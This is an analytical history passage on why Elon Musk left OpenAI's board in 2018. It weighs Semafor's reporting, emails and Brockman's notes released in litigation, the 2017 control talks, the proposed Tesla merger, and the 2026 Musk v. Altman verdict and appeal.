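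Semafor had eight informants, a good number for a private quarrel among a few founders, but they could have repeated what they heard from the same colleagues. Some may also have wanted to defend Altman, whom Musk had been attacking in public for weeks. Semafor was certainly wrong about some of the money. It reported that Musk had already contributed $100 million, the figure he had tweeted nine days earlier, and that his payments stopped after he left. The informants may have been thinking of his quarterly donations, which had ended before he resigned, and may not have known that he still paid the rent.

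The site also wrote that Musk's withdrawal left OpenAI unable to pay for training AI models on supercomputers, and that OpenAI then created its for-profit arm. However, Altman told Musk in a December 2018 email that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Altman may have been counting on investors in the new subsidiary, but OpenAI was not about to run out of cash when it announced OpenAI LP three months later, though it wanted far more money than Musk had ever given.

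These errors do not affect the central claim that Musk tried to take over OpenAI and was refused, which other outlets soon adopted. By May, The Tribune was reporting both the takeover attempt and the broken billion-dollar promise. Fortune's coverage shows the change most clearly. In 2018, Huddleston wrote there that Musk was leaving because of potential conflicts with his work at Tesla. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, crediting Semafor, that Musk had offered to lead OpenAI and left after being rebuffed. Two months later, Fortune stated without attribution that he had left the board "after a power struggle".

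## What emails and testimony disclosed from 2024 to 2026 show about the reasons

Semafor had relied on unnamed sources, but Musk's lawsuits brought out emails, private notes and sworn testimony. He first sued OpenAI in state court on 29 February 2024, and five days later OpenAI responded with a post quoting some of his old emails. He dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August. On 13 December 2024 OpenAI published a much larger set of emails and text messages. The federal case, Musk v. Altman, later added Brockman's private notes and three weeks of testimony.

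Both sides released documents selectively. OpenAI blacked out parts of several emails in its December post, and Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* described the company's aim as "pretty clear". Musk's lawyers quoted the most embarrassing lines in Brockman's notes, and OpenAI responded by publishing other notes from the same months. In the public copy of its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) redacted the passages on either side of a sentence stating that it "did not combine with Tesla". Emails from the time are still better evidence of motive than the parties' memories eight years later, but the public has mostly seen emails that helped one side's case.

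### The talks of autumn 2017

The quarrel began with the cost of computing. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Ten billion dollars was about 75 times what OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020.

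Musk did not object to a for-profit company as such. He had suggested one, with a nonprofit alongside it, before OpenAI's launch in 2015. On 13 July 2017 Brockman texted Zilis, who was acting as a go-between, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. In August, after OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. OpenAI has published notes of a call in which Musk and Sutskever discussed a "B-corp", a company committed to a public benefit as well as profit. Musk said it sounded like the right move, though he wanted to keep the nonprofit "in some form".

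The founders disagreed about who would control the new company. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI says he told the others on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

In mid-September Musk emailed Sutskever a plan for the board. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats, and the first investors, mainly Musk, would appoint four, "not three", giving the investors a majority instead of a tie. Musk acknowledged that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but wrote that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

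Musk defended the plan the same way at trial. According to the Associated Press, he compared the plan to his stake in Tesla, which began as a majority and has fallen to about 15 per cent. OpenAI replied that nobody had assured it that he would give up his board majority.

Musk's own email supports OpenAI on this point. Under his rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked every newcomer, keeping the board at seven with Musk in the majority. The three founders could have blocked newcomers too, but a deadlock would have favoured him. He may well have intended to let his control shrink, but the rules did not require him to.

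Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies on 15 September. Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had been close to a final commitment and had kept quiet about their worries for fear of losing both men. They told Musk that his proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. They also said they did not understand why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much, and that his stated reasons had changed.

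Tesla was one of Sutskever and Brockman's "smaller concerns". The founders were considering buying Cerebras, a chip startup, and the two men expected Musk to do it through Tesla. They objected that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. This was an ordinary conflict of interest, and they described it to Musk in writing five months before OpenAI told the public about a "potential future conflict".

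Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. Brockman and Sutskever could leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", but he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. He also withdrew his earlier terms. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operations, which helps to explain why it featured Hoffman so prominently in the February 2018 post.

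### What Brockman wrote in private

Altman and Brockman assured Musk, partly through messages to Zilis, that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. In the summary judgment order, which FindLaw reproduces, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Zilis "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee", but she had not yet joined the board in 2017.

Brockman's private notes from the same weeks differ sharply from the assurances. In September he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. After talking with Sutskever on 6 November, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp" and could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. If they turned it into a B-corp three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want [Musk] out."

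Brockman's notes damage his side's case, because he predicted in them that Musk would one day be right to say that Brockman and his colleagues had not been honest with him. But Brockman was also debating with himself, and wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him.

The notes are weaker evidence about the resignation. They show a wish to be rid of Musk, but they don't prove that anyone pushed him out, and nobody asks him to leave in the published emails. In January 2018 Brockman was still asking him to suggest directors. The notes could not have influenced Musk, because he saw them only when his lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit. At most he sensed what was in them, and his remark about being a fool suggests that he had begun to sense it in September.

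### The turn to Tesla

After the talks failed, Musk suggested that OpenAI become part of Tesla. OpenAI says he promised an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially, but that its team did not want to work in an AI laboratory inside a carmaker. Zilis testified that a seat on Tesla's board was also "on the table" for Altman around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

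On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He refused to support an initial coin offering (a public sale of new cryptocurrency tokens), which the founders had considered as a way to raise money. He called the board "very weak" and said he had had trouble engaging in recent months because he was unhappy with how they had managed things. Unless they fixed this, he wrote, his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association with OpenAI. He did not want people to overestimate his influence at OpenAI or the time he gave it.

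In the opening timeline of its December post, OpenAI summarised Musk's 31 January email as a warning that it would fail "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk had not written that. He named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and added, "Perhaps both simultaneously." Although the first would need much larger donations and more credible directors, he was at least describing a way to stay.

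Brockman replied that night, proposing that OpenAI grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and build custom hardware and a huge data centre. He also wrote that OpenAI would "try our best to remain a non-profit", a line the judge later quoted as a continuing assurance to Musk. But earlier in the email he reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people they had approached, and said that Altman was working on a new way to raise funds. Musk could have read the email as a promise to remain a non-profit or as a warning that this might change.

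Brockman also defended OpenAI's publication record against a chart that "Andrej" had sent. The thread's subject line was "Top AI institutions today", so the comparison that set off Musk's complaint apparently came from Karpathy, who was seven months into his job at Tesla.

In early February Musk forwarded the founders an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", meaning that Tesla's profits would pay for OpenAI's research. Karpathy was identified at the trial as the email's author. Musk called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero.

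Judge Gonzalez Rogers dated Musk's proposal to merge OpenAI with Tesla to 2017 and attributed the phrase "cash cow" to him, in a part of her order that she described as undisputed. OpenAI dates the forwarded email from Karpathy to early February 2018. Musk probably first raised the merger in late 2017 and returned to it in February, taking the phrase from Karpathy's email. The February date puts his request that OpenAI join Tesla within three weeks of his resignation.

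Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Tesla had hired away from OpenAI, was now advising Musk, an OpenAI director, that Tesla should absorb the laboratory. Karpathy may have been right that a charity could not keep up with Google. But Musk had a conflict of interest. As chief executive of the proposed buyer, he could not give OpenAI disinterested advice on whether to accept.

In texts with Zilis on 16 February, Musk discussed the competition over talent and moving "three or four people" to Tesla. The texts do not prove that he made any offers, so they do not contradict his testimony that he did not think he had seriously recruited anyone besides Karpathy. But they show that four days before OpenAI announced his departure and described his conflict of interest as potential, he was planning to recruit more than one person.

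### The farewell meeting

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, the day of OpenAI's post. According to OpenAI, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would pursue advanced AI research at Tesla, the only organization he believed could obtain that much. OpenAI had made the stronger claim in its March 2024 post that he planned to build "an AGI competitor within Tesla". Joshua Achiam's testimony about Musk's recruiting plans is closer to the milder version. OpenAI does not mention the "jackass" remark that came up at the trial in either post, so its account does not help establish whether Musk made it at this meeting.

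OpenAI also wrote in March 2024 that Musk said when he left that its probability of success was 0. He gave that figure in an email from December 2018, ten months after he resigned. He may have said the same thing earlier, and "certain failure" means as much, but OpenAI could also have wrongly placed the later remark at the time of his departure.

The date of the resignation is uncertain. Gonzalez Rogers gave it as 20 February, while OpenAI wrote in its motion that it took effect on 21 February, the date in its tax filing. Zilis's email of 25 March, with a backdated resignation, suggests that Musk left in practice on the day of the announcement and that the paperwork followed at least a month later.

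### Weighing the reasons

Musk's conflict of interest with Tesla was real, but it does not explain the timing of his departure very well. He wanted OpenAI's researchers, meant to do advanced AI research at Tesla, and had just tried to bring OpenAI into the company. He could not properly have done all this as an OpenAI director. But the conflict had existed since at least June 2017, when Tesla hired Karpathy, and Musk did not mention it in his email of 31 January. In that email he suggested that OpenAI and Tesla's AI group might both expand at once, which he is unlikely to have proposed if divided loyalties troubled him. The conflict became difficult to manage once he had settled on Tesla and the others at OpenAI would not follow.

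At the trial, OpenAI attributed Musk's departure to a lost struggle for control. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported the company's argument that he sued because he could not have unilateral control of it. The September emails leave little doubt that he sought control, at least at first. When the talks collapsed, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI, though he kept paying its rent. But he stayed on the board for another five months, and in January he complained about money, management and the quality of the directors, not about his own powers.

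The Tesla proposal makes the struggle for control more relevant to Musk's departure in February. As Tesla's chief executive, he would have run the merged company, so the merger would have given him much of what the founders had refused him in September. Semafor's sources, who dated his takeover bid to early 2018, may have meant this proposal or may have treated the two episodes as one.

Musk's own emails from early 2018 point most directly to a loss of confidence in OpenAI. He was trying to persuade his colleagues to join Tesla, so he had a motive to make them think OpenAI would fail. But he also said Tesla's chances were small, which weakened his pitch, and he repeated his judgment of OpenAI in December 2018, after he had left the board and stopped asking OpenAI to join Tesla. He therefore probably believed what he wrote.

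These motives are fairly easy to reconcile, though the lawyers on both sides had reason not to admit it. Musk thought OpenAI needed far more money and better management, and he believed he could provide both. After the founders rejected his terms and then his Tesla proposal, he had little reason to stay on a board he considered weak. His warning of 31 January fits what followed, since OpenAI did not change in the way he wanted and he publicly reduced his association with it within three weeks. The warning fits less well with OpenAI's statement that he would continue to advise it, because he had told the founders that his involvement would fall to almost nothing.

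### The verdict and the appeal

The court never had to choose between these explanations. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed his remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as untimely. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing.

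Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult and said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

In November 2026, an OpenAI web page described the outcome as "a verdict that the court has affirmed". This more likely refers to Gonzalez Rogers's decision in May to accept the jury's findings than to a victory on appeal, because OpenAI did not name the Ninth Circuit, as it surely would have after winning there.
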